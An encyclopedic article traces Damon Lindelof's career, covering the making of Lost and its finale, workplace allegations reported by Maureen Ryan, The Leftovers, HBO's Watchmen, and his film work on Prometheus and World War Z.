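# Damon Lindelof's career, from Lost and The Leftovers to Mrs. Davis

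## How did Damon Lindelof get into television, and what was the part he played in Lost?

Damon Lindelof (born 1973) is an American television writer and producer. He co-created *Lost*, *The Leftovers*, *Mrs. Davis* and *Lanterns*, and created HBO's *Watchmen*. *Lost*, which ABC broadcast from 2004 to 2010, made him well known, and people still ask him about its ending.

### The way in

Lindelof grew up in New Jersey, went to film school at New York University and drove to Los Angeles in 1994 with his college roommate. He told the screenwriter John August on August's podcast that he knew nobody there (*Scriptnotes, Ep 296*, 2017). He and his roommate answered advertisements in the trade papers, faxed their résumés from a copy shop and turned internships into assistant jobs. Lindelof read scripts at Paramount, Fox and the Ladd Company.

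In his spare time he wrote screenplays. One was an action film about a rich hemophiliac who has to rescue a neighbor from kidnappers without getting cut. Another, a violent comic western called *The Perfectionists*, reached the semi-final of the Motion Picture Academy's Nicholl Fellowship, a screenwriting competition, in 1999. He recalled that about 5,000 scripts had been entered and perhaps 50 remained. He thought a rejection would convince him again that he was a terrible writer, so he emailed everyone he knew without waiting for the competition's next letter.

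Lindelof had television in mind because of the writers' room, where staff writers plan a series together before writing individual episodes. He thought film writers got conflicting notes from the producer and the studio, then lost the job if the next draft disappointed. His friend Julie Plec answered at once. She worked for Kevin Williamson, the creator of *Dawson's Creek*, whose new ABC drama *Wasteland* needed a writers' assistant to take down what the writers said and, by custom, keep quiet. This was a Thursday, and the job began on Monday.

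Within six weeks *Wasteland* had lost its showrunner, the writer-producer with final creative and managerial control of a series. Most of the senior writers had also left, and there was no material beyond the fifth episode. Lindelof spent two days writing an episode on spec, meaning that nobody had commissioned it, and told the staff writers to put their own names on it. Williamson came over to his desk, asked whether he had an agent, and told him to get one. Lindelof attributes this to desperation. He told August that if the show had been a success, he would have spent the season taking notes. *Wasteland* made 13 episodes, and Lindelof remembers two of them airing, but the show got him an agent and into the Writers Guild.

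After some work on the anthology series *Undressed*, Lindelof joined the CBS police drama *Nash Bridges* for its last season in 2000–2001. Its showrunner, Carlton Cuse, was rebuilding the staff and had read two of Lindelof's samples, a one-act play about time travel and a spec episode of *The Sopranos*. Cuse spent most of the interview asking Lindelof about his family. Lindelof says Cuse taught him almost everything he knows about putting a staff together, including the rule against hiring three people who are good at the same thing. He then spent three seasons on NBC's *Crossing Jordan*, where he wrote nine episodes and rose to supervising producer. When ABC called in January 2004, he had worked in television for about five years and had never run a series.

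### How ABC got *Lost*

The most precisely dated account of what happened next comes from a lawsuit. Anthony Spinner, a producer who had written a plane-crash script for ABC in 1977, sued the network, claiming it had used his ideas. He lost, and the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Spinner v. American Broadcasting Companies, Inc* (2013) traces the making of *Lost* through its drafts and emails, in places day by day.

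The idea for *Lost* came from Lloyd Braun, then chairman of ABC's entertainment group. On a beach in Hawaii around New Year 2003, Braun thought of crossing the Tom Hanks film *Cast Away* with the reality show *Survivor*. He pitched it at a company retreat that July. Some colleagues laughed, according to a 2007 profile in Chicago magazine, but the ABC executive Thom Sherman took it to the production company Spelling, which gave it to the writer Jeffrey Lieber.

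Lieber wanted a realistic drama, modeled on *Lord of the Flies*, about people rebuilding a society, and called it *Nowhere*. ABC's development team liked it, and their only major complaint about his outline was that a shark attack was too unrealistic. Braun read the script over Christmas and disliked it. Lieber rewrote it in a week without anyone telling him what was wrong, and ABC dropped him in early January.

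That was very late in the year to start again. In a 2023 SlashFilm interview, *Damon Lindelof On Mrs. Davis, The State Of Streaming, And More*, Lindelof described how networks bought dramas in 2004. Writers pitched between roughly October and January. If a network liked a pitch, it commissioned an outline and a script for a pilot, the first episode, and by the end of January it chose which pilots to shoot. It decided whether to order a series only after seeing the finished pilot. A television writer quoted in Chicago magazine estimated that a network bought about 100 projects a year, shot 15, aired seven and kept two or three past the first year. Under those conditions, nobody spent months designing later seasons. Lindelof said that all the effort went into one episode, and that a series that then failed to draw 8 to 10 million viewers on the night would be off the air within about six weeks.

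Braun turned to J.J. Abrams, who was busy running the spy series *Alias* for ABC and needed a co-writer. Abrams and Lindelof, who would later make films together, first met on January 12, 2004, with three of Abrams's *Alias* colleagues and two ABC executives also there. The California Court of Appeal lists the ideas that came out of the meeting: the series would open on a man waking up after the crash, every character would have a secret past revealed in flashbacks, one character per episode, and the island would be supernatural and already inhabited by other people.

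Lindelof wrote this up the same night in six pages, including a list of odd things that might happen in the pilot, such as something very big moving through the trees and a distress call in French that has been repeating for years. He went through at least four more versions by January 16, when he sent ABC a 21-page outline. Braun called the next day to say that ABC would shoot the pilot, though there was no script yet. Lindelof and Abrams finished a first draft on February 24 and the final one on April 19, casting as they went and changing parts to suit the actors. Yunjin Kim, for instance, auditioned for Kate, the female lead, and they wrote a new character for her instead.

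The two accounts differ on who first thought of a supernatural island. According to Chicago magazine, Abrams took the idea to Braun before Lindelof joined the project. According to the court, the idea arose at the January 12 meeting. The court relied on sworn statements from Abrams and Lindelof themselves, though dated emails supported them. What Lindelof contributed over the next four days is much easier to establish, because he wrote the notes and the outline, and ABC agreed to make the pilot based on the outline alone.

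### Three names on the credit

Lieber had no further part in the series, yet every episode names him as co-creator, ahead of Abrams and Lindelof. The "created by" credit, which brings payment, goes to those who originated the material, whether or not they ran the series afterwards. ABC and its sister studio argued that Lieber had contributed nothing. The Writers Guild, which settles such disputes, sent the case to arbitration, in which three anonymous members compare the drafts. Lieber gave them ten pages of parallels between his script and the one ABC shot. According to Lieber, they awarded him 60 percent of the credit and left Abrams and Lindelof to split the rest. The Guild would not discuss the case, so Lieber is the only source for those figures.

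The evidence on whether that was fair is mixed. Lieber's outline of September 2003 had a doctor, a drug addict and a military officer among the survivors. Lindelof's notes of January 12 have none of these. In them Jack is a born leader, Charlie is an antisocial antihero, and the character who became Sayid is an engineer. In later documents Jack becomes a doctor, Charlie an addict and Sayid a former Iraqi officer. Lindelof had read Lieber's script at some point (Abrams had not), so he may have borrowed from it. But Spinner's 1977 script, which none of them had seen, also has a physician, an ex-military leader and a rich girl with a drug habit. That supports a former ABC executive's claim to Chicago magazine that ten writers given the same premise would have come up with the same people. Lieber's outline also gave the main characters mysterious backgrounds. The monster, the supernatural island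 and the flashbacks came later, from Abrams and Lindelof. Lieber watched the premiere at home and was astonished that the network that had cut his shark was now showing a polar bear in the jungle.

### Running the series with Cuse

The pilot cost between $10 million and $14 million, when an hour-long pilot averaged about $4 million. ABC's parent company, Disney, fired Braun before the pilot aired in two parts on September 22 and 29, 2004. The first season averaged nearly 16 million viewers and helped lift ABC out of a long slump. In September 2005, *Lost* won the Emmy for best drama series.

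Abrams left partway through the first season to direct a film. Cuse, Lindelof's old boss, joined as co-showrunner, and the two ran *Lost* together until it ended. Lindelof has a writing credit on 45 of the 121 episodes. The writers worked in Los Angeles while the crew filmed in Hawaii under a producing director, Jack Bender, and Lindelof and Cuse came to prefer that writers stay away from the set. Because of commercial breaks, the scripts had to build to a jolt about every seven pages. This made it easy to divide an episode by acts, with Lindelof writing the opening and two colleagues writing three of the others.

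Lost relied on unanswered questions. Something made of black smoke roamed the jungle. A man in an underground station had to enter a code every 108 minutes to prevent a catastrophe, and the same six numbers kept turning up in the characters' lives. Maisonneuve (2015) recalled nights on message boards hunting for missed clues, believing that every name and reference had a purpose. Lindelof and Cuse encouraged this kind of searching by making an official podcast, talking with fans and publicly ruling out theories.

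Viewers of Lost wanted to know whether the writers were making the story up as they went along, and whether the writers listened to fans. Lindelof told August that fans hoped to hear "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, but that these answers contradict each other because the audience cannot change a story that is already planned.

The surviving evidence suggests that the writers of Lost planned some of the story but also improvised heavily. By May 2004 they had a "bible", a reference document with character biographies and about 30 ideas for future stories, but this was far short of a plan for 121 episodes. They hired Michael Emerson for three episodes and ended up making his character, Ben Linus, one of the main figures of the series. Halfway through the third season, they killed off an unpopular couple by having them buried alive.

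The writers could not pace the answers because they did not know how long the series would last. Eddy (2026), in *'Lanterns' Won't Go on Too Long Like 'Lost' Did*, reported Lindelof's remarks at an August 2026 press conference. He said that viewers kept asking for answers and the writers wanted to give them, but "once we start answering mysteries, the show is coming down the hill". ABC did not want to end a hit show. Pajiba quoted him from the same event as saying that he and his colleagues had to "aggressively fight for an end date" from the premiere onward.

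ABC's reluctance to set an end date is understandable. Even in its last season, *Lost* averaged about 10 million viewers, within the range that Lindelof says a series needed to survive. He and Abrams had also sold it in 2004 by promising that each episode would stand alone and that there was no ultimate mystery to solve, a promise they did not intend to keep. If ABC believed them, it had no reason to think the story needed an end. ABC eventually agreed to an end date, which shortened the seasons from 25, 24 and 23 episodes in the first three to 14, 17 and 18 in the last three. Popverse reported that Lindelof said at an online panel in 2020 that fewer episodes would have made a better series.

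### The finale

The last episode, "The End", aired on May 23, 2010. The final season had told two stories side by side. In one, the survivors fight to stop the smoke monster from leaving the island. In the other, the plane never crashes, and the same people lead slightly different lives in Los Angeles. The finale reveals that the island story really happened and that the second story takes place after death, in a kind of purgatory where the characters find one another again before moving on together. On the island, Jack saves the island and dies in the spot where he woke up in the pilot, while several others escape by plane.

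Many viewers wrongly concluded that everyone had died in the crash and that the island was purgatory. Fans had proposed this theory so often over the years that the writers had publicly denied it, but then the series ended with a church full of dead people. Anyone who had lost track of which story was which could reasonably think that the theory was right and the denials were false. Other viewers understood the ending but disliked it, or resented how many of the island's mysteries it left unexplained. Their complaints had some merit, because they had been told for six years that everything had a reason.

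Lindelof spent more than three years answering both groups. He repeated that the characters had not been dead the whole time, and joked at his own expense about the people who hated the ending. In late 2013 he announced that he would stop, because he was not going to change anyone's mind. Since then he has talked about *Lost* as a lesson in how long a mystery can run, as in the remarks about its length.

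### The workplace allegations

In May 2023 Vanity Fair published an extract from *Burn It Down*, the journalist Maureen Ryan's book about abuse in Hollywood. Several people who had worked on *Lost* described it to Ryan as a cruel and racist place to work.

Harold Perrineau, a Black actor, played Michael, one of the original survivors. According to Entertainment Tonight's report on the extract, Perrineau said that the cast had ended up in pay tiers with only white actors at the top, and that a producer had defended the attention given to white characters by calling them "relatable". When he raised a concern about a storyline with Lindelof and Cuse, he felt that they were suddenly angry with him. Soon afterwards he learned that he would not be back for the next season. Multiple unnamed sources told Ryan that Lindelof had said Perrineau "called me racist, so I fired his ass".

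Lindelof told Ryan that he did not recall saying this and did not know why anyone would make it up. He and Cuse both gave another reason for Perrineau's departure, saying that the boy who played Michael's son had grown too fast for the story. Perrineau returned in the fourth season. Cuse said that the network had set the pay. Lindelof accepted the larger complaint, saying that the series had focused too much on its white characters and that Perrineau had been "completely and totally right" to object.

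Other allegations concern the writers' room. Monica Owusu-Breen, a Black writer on the third season, called it "relentlessly cruel" and said she had never heard so much racist commentary in one room. She lost the job after being told she did not fit, and was glad to leave. Melinda Hsu Taylor, a writer and producer, said she was punished after writing a successful episode that did not carry the showrunners' names. Ryan also reported that colleagues called an Asian writer "the Korean" to her face. The example came up again in Ryan's NPR interview, in Texas Public Radio's *Beloved TV show 'Lost' wasn't immune to industry's pervasive toxic culture* (2023).

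Lindelof said that Owusu-Breen's account shocked him and that he had "no recollection of those specific things", but added that he was not saying they had not happened. He was "stricken" by Hsu Taylor's account. Cuse wrote that he had not been present for the offensive remarks or heard them, and that nobody had complained to him. Lindelof instead said that throughout the run he had been largely unaware of the harm he was doing to people in the writers' room. Absence would have been a weaker defense for him than for Cuse, since he had told August in 2017 that he was a "room-heavy" showrunner who wanted to be with the writers six to eight hours a day.

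He did accept responsibility as their manager. He told Ryan in 2021 that he had been fundamentally inexperienced as a boss. His job, he said, had been to let writers take creative risks while keeping them safe, and "I failed in that endeavor". A year later he told Ryan that he now treats the people who work for him differently because of those mistakes, and that the people he hurt on *Lost* should not have had to suffer for it.

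## How did The Leftovers and Watchmen change Lindelof's standing?

Two years after *Lost* ended, Lindelof had decided never to work in television again. He recalled in a 2024 New York Times interview, republished by Artdaily, that he did not think he could make anything like *Lost* a second time and saw no point in trying. He changed his mind while reading Tom Perrotta's novel *The Leftovers* (2011), which he found through a review by Stephen King. HBO already had the rights, and Perrotta was attached as a writer.

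### Sharing a writers' room with the novelist

*The Leftovers* ran on HBO for 28 episodes between 2014 and 2017. In the show, 2 percent of the world's population, about 140 million people, vanish at the same instant on October 14, 2011, and nobody can explain why. The story begins three years after the "Sudden Departure" in the small town of Mapleton, New York. Police chief Kevin Garvey's wife has left him to join the Guilty Remnant, a cult whose members dress in white, chain-smoke and refuse to speak. Nora Durst, who falls in love with Kevin, lost her husband and both her children in the Departure.

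The Departure, the town and the cult come from Perrotta's novel. He wanted to tell "the least apocalyptic postapocalyptic story you could tell", in which civilization seems intact and people are bewildered rather than fighting to survive. He asked for a significant role in the writing but knew he needed someone else to run the series. Lindelof became showrunner, and Perrotta stayed in the writers' room for all three seasons. Lindelof told Entertainment Tonight that Hollywood tends to fall in love with a novel and then get rid of the person who wrote it. Perrotta co-wrote eight episodes, and Lindelof has a writing credit on 26.

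The two men argued throughout about the supernatural. Perrotta wanted the Departure to be the only inexplicable event, but Lindelof replied that if the Departure could happen, other miracles could too. Perrotta spent much of the first season in what he called a "defensive crouch", trying to protect his book, but he now thinks that Lindelof largely won and that the series was better for it. Lindelof had his own reason for wanting Perrotta there. His father, who died in 2002, had never given him the approval he wanted for his writing, and since his father's death Lindelof had always needed someone who was hard to please. He treated Perrotta as that person, although Perrotta regularly liked his ideas.

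### A bleak first season

At their first meeting, Lindelof and Perrotta agreed that the first season would end where the book does. After *Lost*, Lindelof did not want to plant mysteries for seasons that might never come. In *Damon Lindelof*, a 2015 Uproxx interview, he said that a series with 24 or 25 hours to fill has to do this, but one with ten episodes does not.

The short season also gave him time to fix mistakes. When he saw a cut of the fourth episode, he thought it would make people stop watching, because half of it followed a soldier who would never appear again. HBO let him shut down production for two weeks and reshoot that half. He said that on *Lost* they would have filmed a bad script anyway. He also told Uproxx that he had been about to quit *Lost* during its first season, and would have if Carlton Cuse had not joined him.

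The season turned out much darker than he had planned. Peter Berg, who directed the pilot, said the material reminded him of the Sandy Hook school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, and he drove Lindelof there while they were scouting locations. Lindelof felt he had no right to be there, but the town's grief stayed with him. He wanted the series to feel post-apocalyptic but look like the real world. He was depressed while he wrote it, and could not say whether the series had caused the depression or the other way round. He also kept out humor because he thought nobody in such a world would joke, and later called this "completely and totally the wrong instinct".

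Critics were divided, though most were favorable. Metacritic, which averages reviews, gave the season 65 out of 100. Some of the hostility came from people still angry about *Lost*, according to /Film's *The Leftovers Ending Explained*, and some from people who found the series too depressing.

### Starting again in Texas

Lindelof accepted HBO's offer of a second season before he had any idea what would happen in it. The first season had used up the novel's story, and when he and Perrotta tried to imagine Kevin still working as police chief in Mapleton, they couldn't come up with anything. They went back to an idea they had dropped from the first season, a town where nobody had departed. In that season's last episode, Nora wrote a letter, taken directly from the book, explaining why she had to leave. She stayed, but Lindelof thought her reasons still held.

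Kevin, Nora and Kevin's daughter move to Jarden, Texas, which has become a pilgrimage site called Miracle. The second season opens with another family, the Murphys, and Kevin and Nora arrive late in the first episode. Lindelof took the idea of changing the setting and much of the cast from *The Wire*. He also restricted each episode to the point of view of a few characters. Two first-season episodes that each followed one person had been well received, and they reminded him of the flashbacks on *Lost*, his favorite part of writing that series.

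The second season was also stranger and funnier. Late in the season, Kevin drinks poison to rid himself of Patti Levin, a dead cult leader who may be haunting him or may be a symptom of psychosis. In the next episode, "International Assassin", he wakes in a hotel as a hired killer assigned to kill Patti, who is running for president. In Uproxx's *Damon Lindelof on ‘The Leftovers’*, published just after the season ended, Lindelof said the early versions had felt pretentious until someone in the room used the word "assassinate". He was nervous about pitching the idea, but HBO agreed at once. He co-wrote the episode with Nick Cuse, who had been the writers' assistant in the first season. Lindelof told August that he promoted the assistants from both of the first two seasons to writers, much as Kevin Williamson had promoted him.

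Lindelof objected to calling the new season a reboot because he did not want the series to seem to be apologizing for itself. Critics clearly preferred the new season. Its Metacritic score rose to 80, and many critics liked the ending so much that they urged him to stop there. Lindelof told The Ringer (2017) that he thought they were afraid of investing further in something that might go wrong, not that they considered the story finished.

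### Why HBO kept it

Reviews of The Leftovers improved in its second season, but the average audience for first broadcasts fell by more than half, from 1.6 million viewers to 700,000. Lindelof suggested that people might be waiting to watch the whole season at once, or that talk of a new setting had put them off. He had started giving interviews again because, he said, "I'm fighting for the life of the show".

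On December 10, 2015, four days after the season ended, HBO ordered a third and final season of eight episodes. In a statement quoted in TVLine's *The Leftovers Renewed For Third And 'Wildly Ambiguous' Final Season*, HBO's head of programming, Michael Lombardo, praised the show's originality and its "passionate following" and said he respected Lindelof's decision to finish the story. The ratings were so low that it is hard to know how much choice Lindelof had. But he did get an end date before he started writing, which he had spent years asking ABC for. In a statement quoted by Newsday, he promised a definitive ending, and defined "definitive" as "wildly ambiguous but hopefully mega-emotional".

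Lindelof told SlashFilm in 2023 that *The Leftovers* survived with "no eyeballs" because it was "checking whatever cultural boxes HBO needed it to check". Its third season averaged 860,000 viewers and scored 98 on Metacritic. His explanation is plausible because HBO sells subscriptions, so a series that critics and a devoted minority love can be worth having even if few people watch it on the night. A broadcast network that sold advertising by audience size had much less reason to keep such a series, and Lindelof thinks the show could not have existed in 2004.

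### An ending nobody can check

In the third season, Nora hears of scientists in Australia who say their machine can send people to wherever the departed went. She climbs in, and the series cuts to many years later, when Kevin finds her living alone in the countryside. She tells him that the machine worked and took her to a world where the other 98 percent had vanished. She says she found her children there with their father, saw that they were happy without her, and came back. Kevin says he believes her. The series never shows her journey, and Mic's *Damon Lindelof, Mimi Leder and Tom Perrotta reflect on 'The Leftovers'* pointed out that the episode hints that Nora is a good liar and that her account of getting home is shaky.

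Lindelof originally wanted to show the other world, but gave up the idea because a colleague argued against it. Boris Kachka reported in Vulture's *Behind The Scenes of the Leftovers Finale* that Lindelof thought of this mirror world while filming the pilot. When he revived the idea in January 2016, everyone in the writers' room was enthusiastic except Perrotta, who thought a single authoritative answer would be ridiculous. In Kachka's account, the writer Patrick Somerville then suggested that Nora describe her journey to someone instead. Lindelof objected that the audience would not know whether it was true, and realized as he said it that this was the ending he wanted. However, Lindelof told Uproxx that Perrotta made the suggestion.

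The writers decided whether Nora was telling the truth, to be clear about their own intentions. Lindelof has not said what they decided. He did not tell Carrie Coon, who plays Nora, and according to The Playlist's *The Leftovers Finale Nora's Story* she never asked.

TVLine's *The Leftovers Finale* (2017) called the episode "deeply moving and satisfying", and other critics were just as warm, although the end of *Lost* had annoyed people by also leaving mysteries unexplained. One reason is that Lindelof had said all along that he would not explain the Departure. He also thought the story was fair to viewers, since none of the main characters had the job of finding the cause. The second season's theme song was called "Let the Mystery Be". Viewers of *Lost* had learned from the show to hunt for clues, so they had better reason to feel cheated.

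That cannot be the full explanation, because the third season partly broke the rule. In 2015 Lindelof had said that viewers would expect an answer if, for example, Nora searched for her children, and then he wrote that plot. The writers knew they now had to give the audience something. Nora's story let them offer a complete account of where everyone went, which viewers could accept or reject. Lindelof called this "a reverse Lost" because viewers got an answer they had not expected, instead of expecting one and not getting it.

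Viewers can finish the last scene unsure about the machine, but they know that Kevin and Nora are together again, which is what matters most to the two characters. Perrotta thinks Nora offers Kevin something like a religious story, and that he is willing to believe it if she needs him to. *After the Leftovers*, an academic essay in Post45, likewise argues that whether the story is true matters little to the series.

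The size of the audience probably mattered too. About a million people watched the first broadcast, a tenth of the usual audience for the last season of *Lost*, and most of those who disliked this kind of storytelling had presumably left two seasons earlier. The remaining viewers had also followed the story for only 28 episodes, compared with 121 for *Lost*. The warm reception is good evidence that the ending worked for people who liked *The Leftovers*, but it does not show that the much larger audience of *Lost* would have accepted it.

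### A sequel to *Watchmen*

Critics admired Lindelof's work on *The Leftovers*, but the television industry gave it little recognition. It received only one Emmy nomination in three seasons, for guest actress Ann Dowd. The show also led HBO to offer him *Watchmen*. He had loved the comic since he was a teenager but had turned down at least two earlier offers to adapt it, partly because they came soon after Zack Snyder's 2009 film, which he did not think he could improve on.

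The comic, which Alan Moore wrote and Dave Gibbons drew, began publication in 1986 and is set in an alternative America that has outlawed masked vigilantes. One of them, Adrian Veidt, fakes an alien attack that kills millions in New York, hoping to frighten the superpowers out of a nuclear war.

Lindelof decided to leave that story as it was and write what happened 34 years later. He explained this in an open letter to fans on May 22, 2018, about a week before shooting began, and called his approach a "remix". A sequel let him avoid competing with the comic and the film, and look for a modern equivalent of the comic's fear of nuclear war. He chose racism, and said that leaving race out of a political story in 2019 "almost felt borderline irresponsible".

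The series is set in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and opens with the 1921 massacre, in which white attackers destroyed the city's prosperous Black district of Greenwood, partly from the air. Lindelof had learned of the massacre from Ta-Nehisi Coates's 2014 essay "The Case for Reparations", and was struck by how little he could find about it. In the present day, Black detective Angela Abar (Regina King) investigates the hanging of her white police chief. Her main suspects are white supremacists who wear the mask of Rorschach, a vigilante from the comic. Some fans of Rorschach resented this. Lindelof answered that the character had been dead for more than 30 years and could not stop racists from misusing his image.

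### The writers' room and "This Extraordinary Being"

Lindelof, who is white, hired a writing staff that was half Black and half female. At least four of the writers, Lila Byock, Nick Cuse, Tom Spezialy and Carly Wray, came with him from *The Leftovers*. Cord Jefferson, Christal Henry and others were new. Lindelof has a writing credit on eight of the nine episodes and shares seven of those credits.

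Hooded Justice, the first masked hero, appears in only a few panels of the comic, which never reveals who he is. Lindelof proposed to the writers that Hooded Justice was a Black man and Angela's grandfather. The premise needed a lot of work, and one of the first jobs he gave them was to figure out how a Black man in the 1930s could have become that hero. Their answer became the sixth episode, "This Extraordinary Being", which Lindelof wrote with Jefferson.

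Angela has swallowed pills that contain her grandfather's memories, and in this episode she relives them as him. Will Reeves, who survived the Tulsa massacre as a child, joins the New York police in 1938. He discovers a white supremacist plot, and his fellow officers put a hood over his head and hang him from a tree, cutting him down just before he dies. Walking home, he sees a gang attacking a couple, pulls the hood back on and fights them off, and the newspapers celebrate a mysterious hero. Will later joins a team of masked crime fighters, but the team's leader refuses to help him stop the plot. Will kills the plotters himself, and his wife leaves him because his anger frightens her.

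This fits the comic, which never rules out a Black Hooded Justice, but it changes what the costume means. Will wears a mask because white policemen tried to lynch him, and he has to keep it on because the public would not accept a Black hero. The writers also included a fictional television show, *American Hero Story*, in which a white actor plays Hooded Justice. Jefferson said they meant it to be "cheesy", the opposite of what they were making. The episode ends by solving the murder, showing Will use the plotters' hypnosis device to make the police chief hang himself.

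Lindelof had settled the main secrets before the Watchmen pilot, including the identity of Hooded Justice, and left the writers to work out later how to reveal each one. He said that experience had taught him "you need to know the answers to the mysteries". He had planned ten episodes, but after the sixth he felt the end was close and one of the remaining four would be filler, so he cut it.

The writers who later accused *Lost* of racism said they were isolated in the writers' room and could not object safely. On *Watchmen*, Black writers made up half the staff and worked on the central story from the beginning. Lindelof had changed how he hired and what he asked writers to do, but this doesn't show how he treated them day to day, and most published descriptions of the room come from people who were promoting the series.

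### Alan Moore's refusal

Moore wanted nothing to do with the series. After disputes with DC Comics, which publishes *Watchmen*, and with the producers of earlier films, he had asked for his name to be removed from screen versions of his work from that period. The credits therefore name only Gibbons, who supported the series and drew illustrations for it.

Lindelof wrote to Moore hoping for his blessing. In 2022 Moore described the letter as "neurotic rambling" and said that Lindelof had introduced himself as "one of the bastards currently destroying Watchmen". Moore replied asking him not to get in touch again. If Moore's account is right, Lindelof did not dispute that Moore would hate what he was doing. He went ahead anyway, with the permission of the company that controlled the rights. Leaving the original story alone may have been more respectful than filming it again, but Moore objected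 to being associated with any such project.

### The Emmys, and no second season

First broadcasts of *Watchmen* averaged about 760,000 viewers, fewer than the last season of *The Leftovers*, but by 2019 first-broadcast ratings were a much weaker measure of a show's audience. HBO estimated that only about a tenth of the show's viewers watched on Sunday night, and reported that 9.6 million people had seen the first episode by early December. HBO's figures include streaming and repeats, so they are not comparable with the ratings for *The Leftovers*, but they suggest that Lindelof had a hit as well as a critical success.

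In 2020 *Watchmen* received 26 Emmy nominations and won 11 awards, more than any other series that year. Lindelof shared two of them, the award for outstanding limited series with 11 other producers and the award for writing with Jefferson, for "This Extraordinary Being". Regina King and Yahya Abdul-Mateen II won for their acting, and the other seven awards were for casting, cinematography, costumes, music, editing, sound editing and sound mixing. Taylor (2026), in *Every Damon Lindelof Show Ranked, from ‘Lost’ to ‘Lanterns’*, calls Lindelof a "patron saint" of HBO, a description that would have seemed odd in 2013.

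*Watchmen* won as a limited series only because Lindelof had declined to make more of it. HBO had promoted it as a continuing drama, and the Writers Guild had nominated it as one. But Lindelof had written the season as a complete story, and said the nine episodes were "sort of everything that I have to say at this point about Watchmen". He did not rule out returning if he had another complete story to tell. He also said *Watchmen* was not his story, and in January 2020 he gave his blessing to anyone who wanted to make a new season without him. HBO's programming chief, Casey Bloys, found it hard to imagine making one without Lindelof, and the following month HBO reclassified *Watchmen* as a limited series.

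## What did Lindelof write for film and for other people's franchises?

Most of the films Lindelof worked on began as other people's stories, and he came to several of them through people he knew from television. He produced Abrams's *Star Trek* (2009) and helped write it without credit. Its credited writers, Alex Kurtzman and Roberto Orci, then wrote two more films with him. The first, *Cowboys & Aliens* (2011), was based on a comic book and has five credited screenwriters, so it is hard to tell what each one contributed. For the second, *Star Trek Into Darkness* (2013), which Lindelof also produced, the three men brought back Khan, the villain of a 1982 *Star Trek* film, and reworked that film's famous death scene so that Kirk dies instead of Spock.

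### *Prometheus*

By 2010, Ridley Scott was preparing a prequel to his film *Alien* (1979). The screenwriter Jon Spaihts had written a first draft in three and a half weeks and then four more substantial ones. According to Alien vs Predator Galaxy's *Engineering Prometheus*, the script was called *Alien Zero* when Lindelof joined in mid-2010. It still contained the monsters from the earlier films. Gizmodo reported that Lindelof told Entertainment Weekly his job was to "scale back the familiar tropes" of an *Alien* film.

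In an interview reposted by Alien Explorations' *Prometheus* (2015), Lindelof said a prequel should contain an idea that viewers don't already have, ideally one that changes how they see the original. His example was a *Star Wars* prequel in which Obi-Wan Kenobi steals Anakin Skywalker's girlfriend. Viewers who then rewatched the first film would think Obi-Wan felt guilty and so let Darth Vader kill him.

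Lindelof found his new idea for *Prometheus* in Spaihts's script, which already had scientists and an android, David, on a ship looking for the beings who created humanity. Lindelof liked the thought of "these idiot humans" searching for their maker in the company of something they had made. In the finished film, David (Michael Fassbender) asks one of the scientists why people built him. The man answers that they did it because they could, and David asks him to imagine how disappointing it would be to hear that from his own creator. Before the release, Lindelof compared this side of the film to *Blade Runner*, Scott's 1982 film about artificial people. He said in GamesRadar+'s *Damon Lindelof talks Michael Fassbender in Prometheus* that he wanted to know what the story looked like "from the robot's point of view".

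Lindelof spent about a year developing the film with Scott, whose new ideas kept sounding to Lindelof like sequels. By the time filming began, Scott was fascinated by David and by Fassbender's performance, and was also talking about a second *Blade Runner*. Lindelof told SlashFilm that he replied, "If you're obsessed with David, why don't you just do another 'Blade Runner?'" Scott went on to direct *Alien: Covenant* (2017), in which David is a central character, and was an executive producer of *Blade Runner 2049*, released the same year. Lindelof worked on neither. He said that he and Scott never seriously discussed him writing another film, and that he already had *The Leftovers* and *Tomorrowland* coming up.

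*Prometheus* made more than $400 million, which helped Scott get his sequel, but it divided audiences, as Barone (2012) had predicted in Complex. The film reveals that the aliens who created humanity had planned to destroy it, and ends with the surviving scientist and what is left of David flying off to find out why. Many viewers blamed Lindelof, whom they already knew for leaving questions open on *Lost*. They had reason to find the ending frustrating, but Lindelof was not solely responsible for it. The search for the creators came from Spaihts, and Scott, who was already thinking about sequels, had his own reasons to leave something for the next film.

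### A new ending for *World War Z*

Max Brooks's novel *World War Z* (2006) consists of interviews with survivors of a long war against zombies. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *World War Z*, the first screenwriter kept the interview format and invented an interviewer, Gerry Lane, for Brad Pitt to play. Matthew Michael Carnahan's later drafts dropped the interviews and sent Lane around the world during the outbreak to find a way to stop it.

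The filmmakers started shooting *World War Z* before they had settled on an ending. In the version they first filmed, zombies overrun Jerusalem, Lane survives a plane crash, and he then joins a huge battle in Moscow's Red Square. The director, Marc Forster, told de Semlyen in *Marc Forster Explains World War Z’s Ending Switch* that audiences would have had "battle fatigue" by then and that trying to outdo Jerusalem was a mistake. He said they never properly worked out the third act because they had to rush to meet a release date. When Paramount's executives watched his cut, nobody spoke. One of them, Marc Evans, remembered thinking that the ending didn't work.

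Pitt asked Lindelof for help with *World War Z*, whose ending Lindelof found "abrupt and incoherent". Lindelof told Vanity Fair that he gave the filmmakers a choice between writing new scenes to give the Moscow material some logic and emotional weight and throwing out everything after Lane leaves Israel. He called the second option a long shot because it meant filming another 30 to 40 minutes, but Paramount agreed to it. According to Screen Rant's *Damon Lindelof Talks ‘World War Z’ Rewrites and the Original Ending*, the reshoots took about seven weeks and contributed to a rise in the budget from $125 million to $200 million. The release moved from December 2012 to June 2013.

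The new ending takes place in a medical research station in Wales. Lane has noticed that zombies ignore people who are seriously ill, and he guesses that the virus avoids hosts who might die before spreading it. To test this, he gets through a wing full of zombies to a store of dangerous germs and infects himself. He then walks back out past the zombies, who ignore him. Lane wins by risking his life on his own theory, which gives the ending the logic and emotional stakes that Lindelof thought the Moscow version lacked.

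It is less clear how much of the *World War Z* ending Lindelof wrote. Screen Rant credited him with the significant work and Drew Goddard, a former *Lost* writer, with little. But Deadline reported in 2012 that Lindelof came up with a possible ending and Goddard did most of the writing, according to Dread Central's *Drew Goddard Rewrites World War Z Ending*. Deadline's version is more likely because it fits the entry in the Encyclopedia, which says that Lindelof devised the third act and Goddard co-wrote it. Lindelof and Goddard share a screenplay credit with Carnahan.

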